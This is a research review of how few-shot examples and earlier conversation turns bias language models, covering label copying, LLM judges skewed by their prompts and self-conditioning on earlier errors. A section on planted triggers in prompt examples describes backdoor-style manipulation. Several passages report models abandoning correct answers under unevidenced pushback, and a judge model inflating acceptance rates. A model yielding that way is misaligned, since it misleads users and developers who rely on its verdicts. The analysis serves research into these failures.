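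Kossen and colleagues then built a task that no model could have seen in training. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked Llama 2 models who had written each one. With enough labelled messages, the models did significantly better than chance, which is possible only if they learn from the pairing of texts and labels. They were still not ideal learners, because they gave more weight to later examples and improved only up to a point when the labels contradicted what they had learned in training.

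Reversed labels provide an even stricter test. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), by Jerry Wei and colleagues, swapped the "positive" and "negative" labels in the examples but scored answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the examples should keep its score, while one that learns the reversed rule should fall below 50%. Small models' scores barely changed, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was applying the reversed rule to new sentences. Larger models also handled meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" better than small ones did.

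The examples consistently redefined the labels, and a user who wrote such a prompt on purpose would want the model to comply. The drop to 22.5% is therefore not a history shortcut, even though the answers are wrong by ordinary standards. The same ability becomes a problem when the labels are mistakes, and nothing in the prompt shows whether they are deliberate. Further training on written instructions made models less likely to follow reversed labels. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31% without this training, but the versions with it did not drop below chance.

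### Copying the most similar example

The examples in the random-label experiments came from anywhere in the dataset, so few resembled the question. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) chose the most similar examples instead, and wrong labels then reduced accuracy much more. A model tends to copy the label of an example that closely resembles the question, which they called the copying effect.

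In their illustration, the model labels a review of a music player that may be cool but isn't worth the price. The closest example is "This player is not worth any price." The model gave the same label as that example, whether it was "great" or "terrible". But there were only three examples, so changing this label also changed the majority label, and majority-label bias would predict the same two answers.

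A second experiment separates the two better. Lyu and colleagues included an example identical to the question, with either the right label or the wrong one. In a prompt of 16 examples, their standard number, one label hardly affects the balance. GPT-J gave the same label as the identical example 90.8% of the time when that label was right and 73.9% when it was wrong. For the larger GPT-NeoX, the figures were 94.2% and 81.7%.

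With two possible labels, GPT-J's accuracy was 90.8% after a right label and 100 − 73.9 = 26.1% after a wrong one. The formula for estimating copying gives s = 0.908 − 0.261 = 0.65, so GPT-J copied in an estimated 65% of trials. The estimate for GPT-NeoX is about 76%. GPT-J's estimated accuracy when not copying is 0.261 / 0.353 = 74%. It scored 73% on these reviews without examples and 82% with ordinary examples that had random labels, so the formula is at best approximate here.

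Copying labels could make a model do worse with examples than without them. When Lyu and colleagues gave GPT-J sentences similar to the one it had to classify, with random labels, it scored 62.1% on product reviews, 11 points less than with no examples. They then used sentences next to the similar ones in the source text and replaced the labels with synonyms, such as "good" for "great", so the model had no exact label to copy. Its score rose to 80.1%.

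People often ask follow-up questions that closely resemble earlier ones, so an earlier answer in a chat may have more influence than a randomly chosen example in a few-shot prompt. Contextual calibration would not remove this influence, since "N/A" does not resemble any of the examples.

### Planted triggers

A model can also link a label to an irrelevant detail. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023), the examples with one label, say "positive", all ended with a trigger such as the word "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut." The researchers then added the trigger to test reviews with the opposite label. A model that has linked the trigger to "positive" will get these reviews wrong.

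GPT-2 large's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63.5% to 22.0% when the trigger was a single word. Adding triggers only to the examples changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and adding them only to the test reviews changed it by less than 4. The large drops therefore came from having triggers in both. A trigger in one of eight examples was enough to reduce accuracy, and reduced it more than triggers in half of them did. Writing the examples that had one label in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible had a similar effect. This is more worrying in practice because real examples are more likely to differ in style than to contain a planted trigger.

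Tang and colleagues also reported that larger models relied more on the triggers. The table shows how many points of accuracy four sizes of Meta's OPT model lost:

| Model | Film reviews, word | Film reviews, sentence | Product reviews, word | Product reviews, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 5.8 | 21.8 | 7.8 | 49.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 3.8 | 58.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 8.5 | 23.6 | 5.4 | 49.2 |
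| OPT-13B | 20.6 | 33.7 | 24.4 | 34.6 |

The largest model lost the most in three columns and the least in the fourth, and the other three models show no steady trend. Song and colleagues cite this study among others for the broader claim that larger models are more prone to shortcuts, plausibly because they learn more from examples in general, including misleading ones. But the largest model here had only 13 billion parameters, and tests on much bigger models gave different results.

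### Correct examples that teach the wrong rule

Those tests came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners, two of which use correctly labeled examples that contain a misleading pattern.

In the first, hindsight neglect, the model has to say whether a person was right to take a bet. In each of the ten examples before the final question, a good bet wins or a bad bet loses, so "did the person win?" gives the same answers as "was the bet worth taking?" The two answers differ in the final question. David took a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and he earned the $5. The expected value is 0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −$46.70, so the decision was wrong, but a model that has learned to judge by the outcome answers that it was right.

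The smallest models scored around chance. Somewhat larger ones scored below chance, which suggests that they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. PaLM's accuracy fell and then rose again as the model got larger, and GPT-4 did well.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM with up to 540 billion parameters and found the same fall and rise on six of the 11 tasks. They suggest, but did not test, that small models can follow neither rule, medium-sized models follow the easier, wrong rule, and the largest models can ignore it and do the real task. If so, Tang and colleagues' models may have been too small to show the recovery.

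In the second task, repetitive algebra, the model solves a simple equation for a letter. The first nine examples have the answer 39, the tenth has the answer 35, and the right answer to the final question is 39 again. A model with a strong recency bias will output 35. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Anthropic's early models got worse with size, PaLM got better with size, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect.

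However, a high score here is only weak evidence that a model is doing algebra, because copying the most common answer also gives 39. In the sample that McKenzie and colleagues print, the final equation is the same as the ninth example with the letter changed, so copying the answer from the most similar example would also work. The task can show that a model has a recency bias, but a model without one may still be copying an answer instead of solving the equation.

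Writing out long reasoning before answering, as many newer models do, did not help in an experiment from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), where the examples were correct but unrepresentative. Models predicted students' grades from habits such as hours of study. More study went with higher grades across all groups combined, but with lower grades within each group. The typical error was about 0.2 grade points when the examples and test students came from the same group, and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from different groups. The error stayed about the same whether models wrote 100 tokens of reasoning or 20,000. The larger error is not clearly the result of a shortcut, because a person with examples from one group could not have known how another group differed.

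### Label bias in models since 2025

The most direct recent test concerns models that grade other models' answers, a common way to save human effort. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used the small model Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. They kept the answers fixed and changed the four graded examples in the judge's prompt. The table gives the results for 200 answers from one dataset, of which human graders accepted 56.5%:

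| "Yes" and "no" among the examples | Accepted by the judge | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

Three "yes" examples raised acceptance by about 30 points, but three "no" examples did not lower it. The pattern was similar on a second dataset, where acceptance was about 20 points too high after mostly "yes" examples. The judge made 73 errors in the last row and between 63 and 82 in the others, so the skewed examples changed the kind of error much more than the number of errors. The results would still mislead a developer, because nearly all the errors now made the graded model look better than it was.

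Ahmad and colleagues think the effect is one-sided because the judge already leans towards "yes", so "no" examples first have to cancel this lean. Their figures don't obviously support that, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did. *RBCorr* (2026), which tested several open models including Llama-3.1-8B, found a moderate lean towards "no" on yes-or-no questions. Ahmad and colleagues also used only one set of examples with mostly "yes" labels, and it contained a different mix of question types. A comparison using single examples found an effect in the same direction, with "yes" examples raising scores by 5 to 7 points, but the size of the main effect remains uncertain.

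Long histories don't necessarily solve the problem. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) asked models whether steps in a piece of reasoning were correct, after histories of 128 to 1,024 judged steps, of which 66% to 95% were correct. In one comparison, few-shot prompting caught only 42 of 104 incorrect steps, while the paper's own method caught 93 and still accepted 96% of the correct ones. A model that always answers "correct" gets high ordinary accuracy when most steps are correct, so the paper uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of incorrect steps rejected. That model would score 50% on this measure. Without a run on balanced histories, it's unclear how many of the 62 missed errors were due to the imbalanced labels.

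Larger models have also given lopsided answers. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled examples and asked them to classify students' learning styles from their chats with an AI. GPT-4o correctly identified 112 of the 114 students of the more common "sensing" type but none of the 39 "intuitive" students. The examples strengthened its preference for "sensing". But it is unclear how much a chat reveals about learning style, and a model that can't tell the types apart is most accurate if it always picks the more common one. Doing that here would have scored 74.5%, slightly more than GPT-4o's 73.2%.

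Both models were already old by late 2026. Comparisons across model sizes suggest that stronger models have less label bias, but still some. In *RBCorr*, larger and instruction-trained versions usually spread their answers more evenly. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), which asked models how pairs of Chinese policy texts relate, found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less skewed than small open models but still favoured some labels. In Song and colleagues' terms, these are mostly preferences the models already have, so they provide little evidence of how easily a run of examples would sway the same models. Ahmad and colleagues' controlled evidence on that point comes from a model with 8 billion parameters.

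Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the labels in the examples as a precaution, but this may not always be enough. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) examined the tendency to favour an answer option because of its position in the list. Giving each option letter an equal share of the examples may have made this bias worse in models with fewer than a trillion parameters. Larger models had less of the bias to begin with, and letting models reason at length before answering almost removed it.

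## Do a model's earlier verdicts pull the next one?

Few-shot examples bias a model towards the most common label, so a run of "no" verdicts in a conversation might make another "no" more likely. Temkit tested this on twelve models and reports a small effect of this kind. But in the paper's own results, the models said "yes" more often after a run of "no" than they did with no history.

### The AMEL experiment

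AMEL stands for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments" (LLM means large language model). Temkit gave the models three yes-or-no tasks: judging whether code is ready for production, whether a forum comment is appropriate, and whether a meal is healthy. Each task had 21 test items: seven clearly good, seven borderline and seven clearly bad. The models judged every item with no history and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns. In these histories the verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit made 84,088 calls to models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

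Temkit scripted the earlier answers, pairing clearly good and clearly bad items with the right verdicts, so the models saw correct verdicts that they had not produced. Temkit also left the models very little room to reason, capping replies at 100 tokens, switching off thinking for Gemini 2.5 Flash and giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the minimum of 256 thinking tokens. The results may not hold for models that reason at length before each verdict.

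The bias score compares how often a model gives a target verdict r* with and without the history:

- BS = P(r* | history) − P(r* | no history)

The target is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after the other two kinds. A positive score means the history made the target verdict more common. The average score was −0.054, which the paper describes as a shift of about five percentage points in the probability of "no". Cohen's d, the average divided by the standard deviation of the scores, was −0.17, a small effect by the usual standards. Ten of the twelve models had an average score reliably different from zero. GPT-4.1 Nano had a d of −0.34 and the much larger GPT-5.2 had −0.17, but Anthropic's three models differed little from one another (−0.22 to −0.17).

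Although the average effect is small, history changed the model's most common verdict in 15.3% of all comparisons and in 29.3% of those about code.

### Which way the verdicts moved

Temkit reads the negative average as a pull towards the history's prevailing verdict, with "no" pulling harder than "yes". The definition of the score rules this out. After mostly-"no" histories the target is "no", so a negative score means that "no" became less common. The table converts the scores into changes in how often the models said "yes":

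| History | Target verdict | Bias score | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Evenly split | "no" | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

All three histories made "yes" more likely, by about nine points on average. The paper's figure of five points comes from averaging scores whose signs mean different things. Temkit's examples confirm the direction. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five rude or inflammatory comments in all ten runs without a history, then accepted all five in every run after ten turns of mostly "no". Temkit also read the model's probabilities directly on the code task. The probability of "Yes" averaged 0.13 without a history and rose after both kinds of lopsided history. Llama 3.2 3B behaved the same way.

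The invariance test compares the two lopsided histories. The models said "yes" about six points more often after mostly "no" than after mostly "yes", so they fail the test, but in the opposite direction from a model that continues a label pattern. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, in which a middling item looks better after bad ones. An earlier summary of the project by Temkit called the effect "assimilation, not contrast", while the later paper describes a mixture of the two. The contrast may come from the bad items in the mostly-"no" histories rather than the verdicts on them.

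Even balanced histories made "yes" more likely. Contrast does not explain this, and the length of the history explains only part of it. Fifty balanced verdicts on code lowered GPT-4.1 Nano's rate of "no" by 30 points, while fifty factual questions and answers lowered it by 5. For Llama 3.2 3B, the drops were 45 and 18 points.

A more likely reason is that the scripted verdicts show the model how strict to be. Without a history, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.13 on code, although a third of the pieces were clearly good. After seeing decent code approved, it approved more. Another of Temkit's results also suggests that the models used the history sensibly. They moved 5.5 points towards the prevailing verdict when it matched the recorded right answer for an item and 11.6 points away from it when it didn't, so in both cases they moved towards the recorded answer. This isn't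 proof of better judgement, because Temkit recorded "yes" for every borderline item as a convention, and five outside raters often disagreed about which pieces of code were borderline.

### How firm the other findings are

Temkit's results suggest that verdicts shifted more on items the model was unsure about. For items where the ten runs without a history split 7 to 3 or more evenly, d was −0.36, against −0.15 for items that always got the same verdict, though both averages mix the three kinds of history. A related correlation between a model's uncertainty and the size of the shift is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance alone makes two sets of ten runs on an evenly balanced item differ by about 18 points on average.

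The shift was about the same after five turns as after fifty. Llama 3.2 3B was a partial exception, since its probability of "Yes" rose by a further 0.13 between five and fifty mostly-"yes" turns. Temkit has no data for fewer than five turns.

Temkit also concludes that the position of the lopsided turns does not matter, but the test could not show whether it does, because those turns had no visible effect. Five mostly-"no" turns gave scores of −0.36 at the start of a 50-turn history, −0.39 at the end and −0.38 when spread throughout. A fully balanced 50-turn history gave the same two models an average of about −0.38 on the same code.

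About 7% of replies were neither "yes" nor "no". Many began with a phrase like "This depends on", and most came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6. Temkit recalculated the result under the two most extreme ways of counting these replies, which gave d values of −0.03 and −0.32. Both extremes are unlikely, because each requires every unclear reply to favour the same conclusion, but the size of the effect is still less certain than the usual margin of error implies.

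### What a judge who used base rates would do

Following a run of "no" is not always a mistake. Suppose a judge starts with a uniform prior, meaning that every possible rate of "yes" from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. After k "yes" verdicts in n items, the chance that the next item deserves a "yes" is:

- P(yes) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

After nine "no" verdicts and one "yes", the judge's prior probability of "yes" is 2/12 = 1/6, or odds of 1 to 5. If the evidence in the next item favours "yes" by 4 to 1, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by 4, giving 4 to 5. That is a probability of 44%, so the judge answers "no". With no history, the judge would have started from even odds, reached 4 to 1, or 80%, and answered "yes".

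| Earlier verdicts | Chance of "yes" before reading the item | Chance of "yes" after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 "no", 1 "yes" | 1/6 | 44% |
| 5 "no", 5 "yes" | 1/2 | 80% |
| 1 "no", 9 "yes" | 5/6 | 95% |

This judge would say "yes" less often after a history of mostly "no" and more often after mostly "yes", with no change after a balanced one. The AMEL models said "yes" more often in all three cases, and the increase was largest after mostly "no". Either they were not using the base rate this way, or another effect outweighed it.

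Temkit rejects gradual Bayesian updating for a different reason: the shift did not grow between 5 and 50 turns. This is weaker evidence than the direction of the shift, because a Bayesian judge also learns most of what there is to learn early on. In the worked case, the probability falls from 80% to 44% after ten verdicts, and only to 34% after fifty verdicts in the same proportion.

Models can learn a base rate from a prompt in simpler settings. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) showed models sequences of coin flips and found that their predictions changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the remaining errors came from poor starting assumptions about the coin. The models in that task only had to estimate the rate, whereas a code reviewer also has to assess the code.

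A judge should use base rates when it is predicting an outcome for an item from the same source and cannot see everything that matters about the item, as with the careless programmer's code. The earlier verdicts must also be reliable. An overly harsh model that relied on its own verdicts would treat them as evidence that the code is bad, and become harsher still. In AMEL the scripted verdicts were right, but Temkit used the same test items after every history, so the history's base rate gave no information about those items, though the models had no way of knowing that.

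### Contrast when models make their own verdicts

Scripted histories don't show how a model responds to verdicts it actually gave, so Temkit had three models judge all 21 items in one conversation. When the good items came first and the bad items last, the rate of "no" rose from 7% to 100%, but it would have risen anyway because the items got worse. When good and bad items alternated, the rate did not drift.

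*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) avoids this problem by using random orders. Three AI judges each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 different orders, with all 30 in one context. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar patterns.

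Part of this 6.4-point gap is arithmetic. Each batch contains the same proposals, so an acceptance leaves one fewer acceptable proposal among the other 29. If every proposal always received the same verdict, this would produce a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. The paper's 95% interval for the gap is 3.9 to 8.9 points, so a real contrast effect probably accounts for the rest. Either way, there is no sign that one acceptance leads to another.

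Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in models that grade documents. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, they asked four models to grade, from 0 to 3, how well documents answered queries such as "how long is life cycle of flea". Each batch began with documents that human assessors had graded either all 0 or all 3. The documents at the end were the same in both cases, and the assessors had graded them 2.

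With four documents in each part, all four models tended to score the final documents lower after excellent ones than after irrelevant ones. This happened for eight or nine of the ten queries, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues call this effect threshold priming and cite an earlier study that found it in human assessors. The influence of the earlier documents was an error, because the prompt defined every grade and the right score for one document didn't depend on the quality of the others.

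GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still showed contrast in longer batches, with eight documents in each part. Llama 2 70B instead gave slightly higher scores after excellent documents, though the difference was barely significant. These models are old, but the random-order experiment of 2026 suggests that contrast has not disappeared.

None of these experiments separates the earlier verdicts from the items they were about, but *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) does. A judge scores a piece of work in one of three conditions: with no mention of earlier rounds, with a note that the work is a revision, or with that note and a low score from an earlier judge. The work stays the same, so the difference between the second and third conditions comes mainly from the earlier score. The paper concludes that earlier scores compromise the judge's independence.

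### History that has nothing to do with the question

Conversations can also lower accuracy without supplying any answer to copy. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues, 2025) used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions, and put up to 64,000 tokens of earlier conversation before each one. This was ordinary chat, other science questions with answers, or questions and answers about subjects such as law and history.

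The largest losses followed the non-science questions when the instructions appeared only once, at the start of the conversation. Repeating the instructions just before the final question recovered most of the loss:

| Model | No history | Instructions at the start only | Instructions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 54.5% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 35.5% | 51.0% |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6% | 12.8% | 43.8% |
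| GPT-4o mini | 45.1% | 20.5% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2% | 19.0% | 36.2% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Three of the models scored below that, which suggests that they often failed to answer in the format that the instructions specified and the scoring required. They may have followed the format of the earlier answers instead. That would be a shortcut in format, and the low scores would not mean that the models had lost the ability to do the science.

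Ordinary chat lowered scores less. GPT-4o's score fell from 52.4% to 45.3% after 4,000 tokens of chat and was 45.8% after 64,000, so here too the length of the history made little difference beyond a certain point. The instructions were next to the question in this condition, so forgetting them cannot explain the drop.

### The same question thirty times

Asking one question repeatedly is a more direct test of copying, because the earlier answers are answers to the current question. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, asked eight models each question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a single conversation where the model could see its previous answers. For an answer a, the B-score is:

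- B-score(a) = P_single(a) − P_multi(a)

An answer's B-score is P_single minus P_multi. P_single is the share of separate conversations in which the model gave that answer, and P_multi is the share of turns in which it gave that answer during one long conversation. A positive score means that the model gave the answer less often when it could see its history. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o answered 7 in about 70% of separate conversations. In one long conversation it gave every digit about equally often, so the B-score for the answer 7 was about 0.6.

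The table shows how often GPT-4o gave its favourite answer to four types of question:

| Type of question | Separate conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 77% | 29% |
| Opinion | 89% | 68% |
| Hard factual question | 68% | 39% |
| Easy factual question | nearly always the right answer | almost unchanged |

These results are strong evidence against copying as a general rule, because a model that copied its answers would have become more repetitive. Earlier answers still influenced later ones. GPT-4o produced an even spread of digits by avoiding those it had already used, whereas a truly random digit does not depend on the digits before it. This behavior is useful for making a balanced list but not for making independent draws.

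The change on hard questions is more difficult to interpret. One of them asks for the 50th decimal digit of pi, which has a single correct answer. Vo and colleagues suggest that repeating the question lets a model reconsider. It may also lead the model to infer that its first answer was unsatisfactory. On easy questions the model ignored any such hint, which fits the general finding that earlier turns matter most when the model is unsure.

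### Keeping or abandoning a first answer

In ordinary use, people ask something once and then question the answer. Models tend to keep a first answer they can see in the conversation until someone suggests an alternative or expresses doubt. They then often abandon it without any new evidence.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, isolated the effect of seeing the first answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. In the second turn they either left its answer visible or replaced it with "xx", and added advice from a second, fictitious model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first one:

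| Test | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| All types of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with their latitudes in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer. Seeing the answer also made it more confident, although the letter "a" or "b" contained no new information about the city. Keeping an earlier answer can be reasonable if it rests on careful work that the model can no longer see, but here the model chose its first answer without any such work.

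The last row suggests that the model was not just repeating a letter from the prompt, since the letter had no effect when it was attributed to another model. Kumaran and colleagues tested copying further with a trivial task, picking the even number out of two. The model changed its answer 8.8% of the time when its right answer was visible, and 74.5% of the time when they had secretly replaced it with the wrong one, so it clearly read the question. The model could do this task perfectly by itself, but its accuracy was 91.2% after a right answer and 74.5% after a wrong one. The formula for estimating copying gives s = 0.912 − 0.745 = 0.17, which means that the visible answer determined the model's response in about one trial in six.

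Opposing advice had too much influence in the other direction. Suppose a model is 75% sure of answer B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A. By Bayes' rule, the chance that B is right becomes:

- 0.75 × 0.30 / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 56%

The model should keep B with less confidence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence after opposing advice 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule requires, but gave supporting advice almost exactly the right weight. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, yet at 77% confidence Gemma still took such an adviser's opposing advice about half the time. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

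A vague prompt can be enough to make a model change its answer. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) followed each question with nine repetitions of "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". On mathematical word problems, "Think again" lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 40.7% to 30.1% at its lowest point. Accuracy moved by no more than 2.8 points when they only repeated the question, so most of the drop came from the suggestion that something was wrong. On a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4o lost only about 2.5 points under "Think again".

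He and colleagues describe the switching with a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. If a right answer becomes wrong with probability p_TF and a wrong answer becomes right with probability p_FT, accuracy eventually settles at:

- Acc∞ = p_FT / (p_TF + p_FT)

For example, if 10% of right answers become wrong and 5% of wrong answers become right at each turn, accuracy settles at 0.05 / 0.15 = 33%. Accuracy therefore falls for a model that started at 41% and rises for one that started at 10%. This helps explain why GPT-4.1 Nano's score rose by about two points on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which it started at around 10%. Random switching moves a very low score towards the level of guessing, so the score can rise without better reasoning.

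Specific alternatives test a model harder than vague doubt does. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, turned medical exam questions into conversations. A model first chose between the right answer and one wrong answer. Each later turn offered another wrong answer and asked whether the model wanted to stick or switch, and the conversation ended at the first mistake. In a second version the right answer was missing, and the model had to keep choosing "None of the above". The table gives results for difficult real cases from the JAMA medical journals:

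| Model | Right, all options at once | Kept the right answer | Kept "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 76.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 52.5% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 37.8% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.7% | 12.8% | 12.8% |

In this design, a model that rejects each wrong suggestion 95% of the time rejects all three only 86% of the time. GPT-5.2 still lost only 2.3 points, and even less on MedQA, the other main exam-style test. Qwen3 32B seems to have failed in a different way. It scored 12.8%, almost exactly the 12.5% chance of winning three coin tosses in a row, and two smaller Qwen3 models scored nearly the same. These models may have had trouble with the format of the conversation.

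Guo and colleagues also report that models abandon "None of the above" more readily than a right answer, with losses on MedQA of 32.4 and 16.4 points respectively. But the paper calculates both losses from the same starting figures, which appear to be rates of choosing the right answer when it was available. The final rates in the table are therefore more dependable than the reported losses.

Switching is the right response when the new option is correct. After a model had rejected one wrong answer, Guo and colleagues offered it either the right answer or another wrong one. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 accepted the right answer 92.9% of the time and the wrong one 20.1% of the time. GPT-4o accepted the right answer 94.4% of the time and the wrong one 53.0% of the time. Qwen3 32B accepted each 47.2% of the time, so it was no more likely to switch when the new answer was right. All the models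 had to answer without writing out their reasoning first.

Later medical studies confirm that many of a model's changes come after a single objection. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a simulated patient objected to a diagnosis three times without giving new clinical information. Claude Sonnet 5 made 70.5% of its changes to the leading diagnosis at the first objection, and Qwen3.5-27B made 81.2% of its changes then. Gemma 3 27B changed more gradually. It had changed 38.4% of its diagnoses after one objection and 71.0% after three.

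When a conversation gives information in stages, models lose some accuracy by answering too early. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) revealed the facts of a case bit by bit and told models to wait until they had enough information. They often answered too soon and got the diagnosis wrong. When the question came only after all the facts, accuracy was almost as high as when the whole case came in a single prompt, even though the facts were still spread over many turns.

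Other people's opinions can be evidence, so a model should not ignore them altogether. *ROUNDS* (2026) tested seven models on 1,035 cases and found that they often dropped a correct diagnosis for a wrong one that someone else had suggested. The same models became more accurate as more members of a five-clinician panel supported the correct diagnosis, even when the majority opinion stayed the same.

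## Do earlier mistakes lead to new ones?

When GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime, it justified the answer with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. In a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) calls this pattern hallucination snowballing. The paper found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 rejected 67% and 87% of their own false justifications, respectively, when asked about them separately.

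Snowballing within a single reply still happens. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had open models write long factual answers and checked their claims. With the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball faster, but this describes the ratio, not how often the models make unsupported claims. The larger model made them less often in both situations. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported about 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model. Multiplying by the ratios gives about 50% and 80% after an unsupported claim.

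A model may make two false claims in a row because it learned little about that part of the subject, rather than because the first claim caused the second. Chakrabarti therefore also adjusted the model's word probabilities between a false claim and the next claim, using a stronger model as a guide. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims, but the stronger model may have contributed some information of its own. The effect of earlier mistakes is easier to isolate in a conversation, because researchers can write those mistakes themselves.

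### Errors in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did this with a very simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives 100 common words whole-number values between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names one or more words, and the model adds their values to a running total and replies with the new total. The paper's example prompt has two words per turn:

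- "alarm, coach": 0 + 88 − 31 = 57
- "doubt, cable": 57 − 64 − 32 = −39

The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Each turn also contains all the information needed to answer it, so mistakes don't come from answering too early, which is common when a task reveals information in stages.

With one word per turn, nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If a model gets every turn right with the same probability p, its chance of a perfect run falls to s after H turns, where:

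- H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a model has a constant 99% chance of getting each turn right, its chance of getting every turn right falls to about 50% after 69 turns. For that chance to drop below 50% within 15 turns, the constant per-turn accuracy would have to be about 95.5% or less, which doesn't fit a near-perfect start. Accuracy on individual turns did decline as the conversation went on.

Sinha and colleagues scored each turn relative to the total before it, so this decline is not just old mistakes being counted again. For example, if a model had written 60 instead of 57, the right next answer would be 60 − 64 − 32 = −36. That leaves two explanations. The model may do worse because the conversation is longer, or its earlier mistakes may make new ones more likely, which the paper calls self-conditioning.

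To separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of conversation length, Sinha and colleagues wrote the earlier replies themselves and made a chosen share of them wrong, keeping the format and number of turns the same. If every earlier answer is right, any loss of accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from length. Any further loss as the share of wrong answers rises comes from the errors.

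At turn 100, accuracy was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further with each increase in the error rate in that history. Length affected larger models less. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right. But their accuracy also fell as the error rate rose, so size did not remove self-conditioning in models that answered without thinking first.

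Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is a by-product of in-context learning. A model that can learn a task from examples may also learn from its own replies that answers in this conversation are often wrong. This would be a history shortcut in the strict sense, because the correct next answer depends on the last total but not on how many earlier totals were wrong.

### Why thinking helped with the sum

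The results changed when Qwen3 models could think before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same at every error rate, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons:

- Reinforcement learning, which rewards these models for reaching right answers, may weaken their tendency to continue whatever text they are given.
- The software removes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model may work on each new turn more independently.

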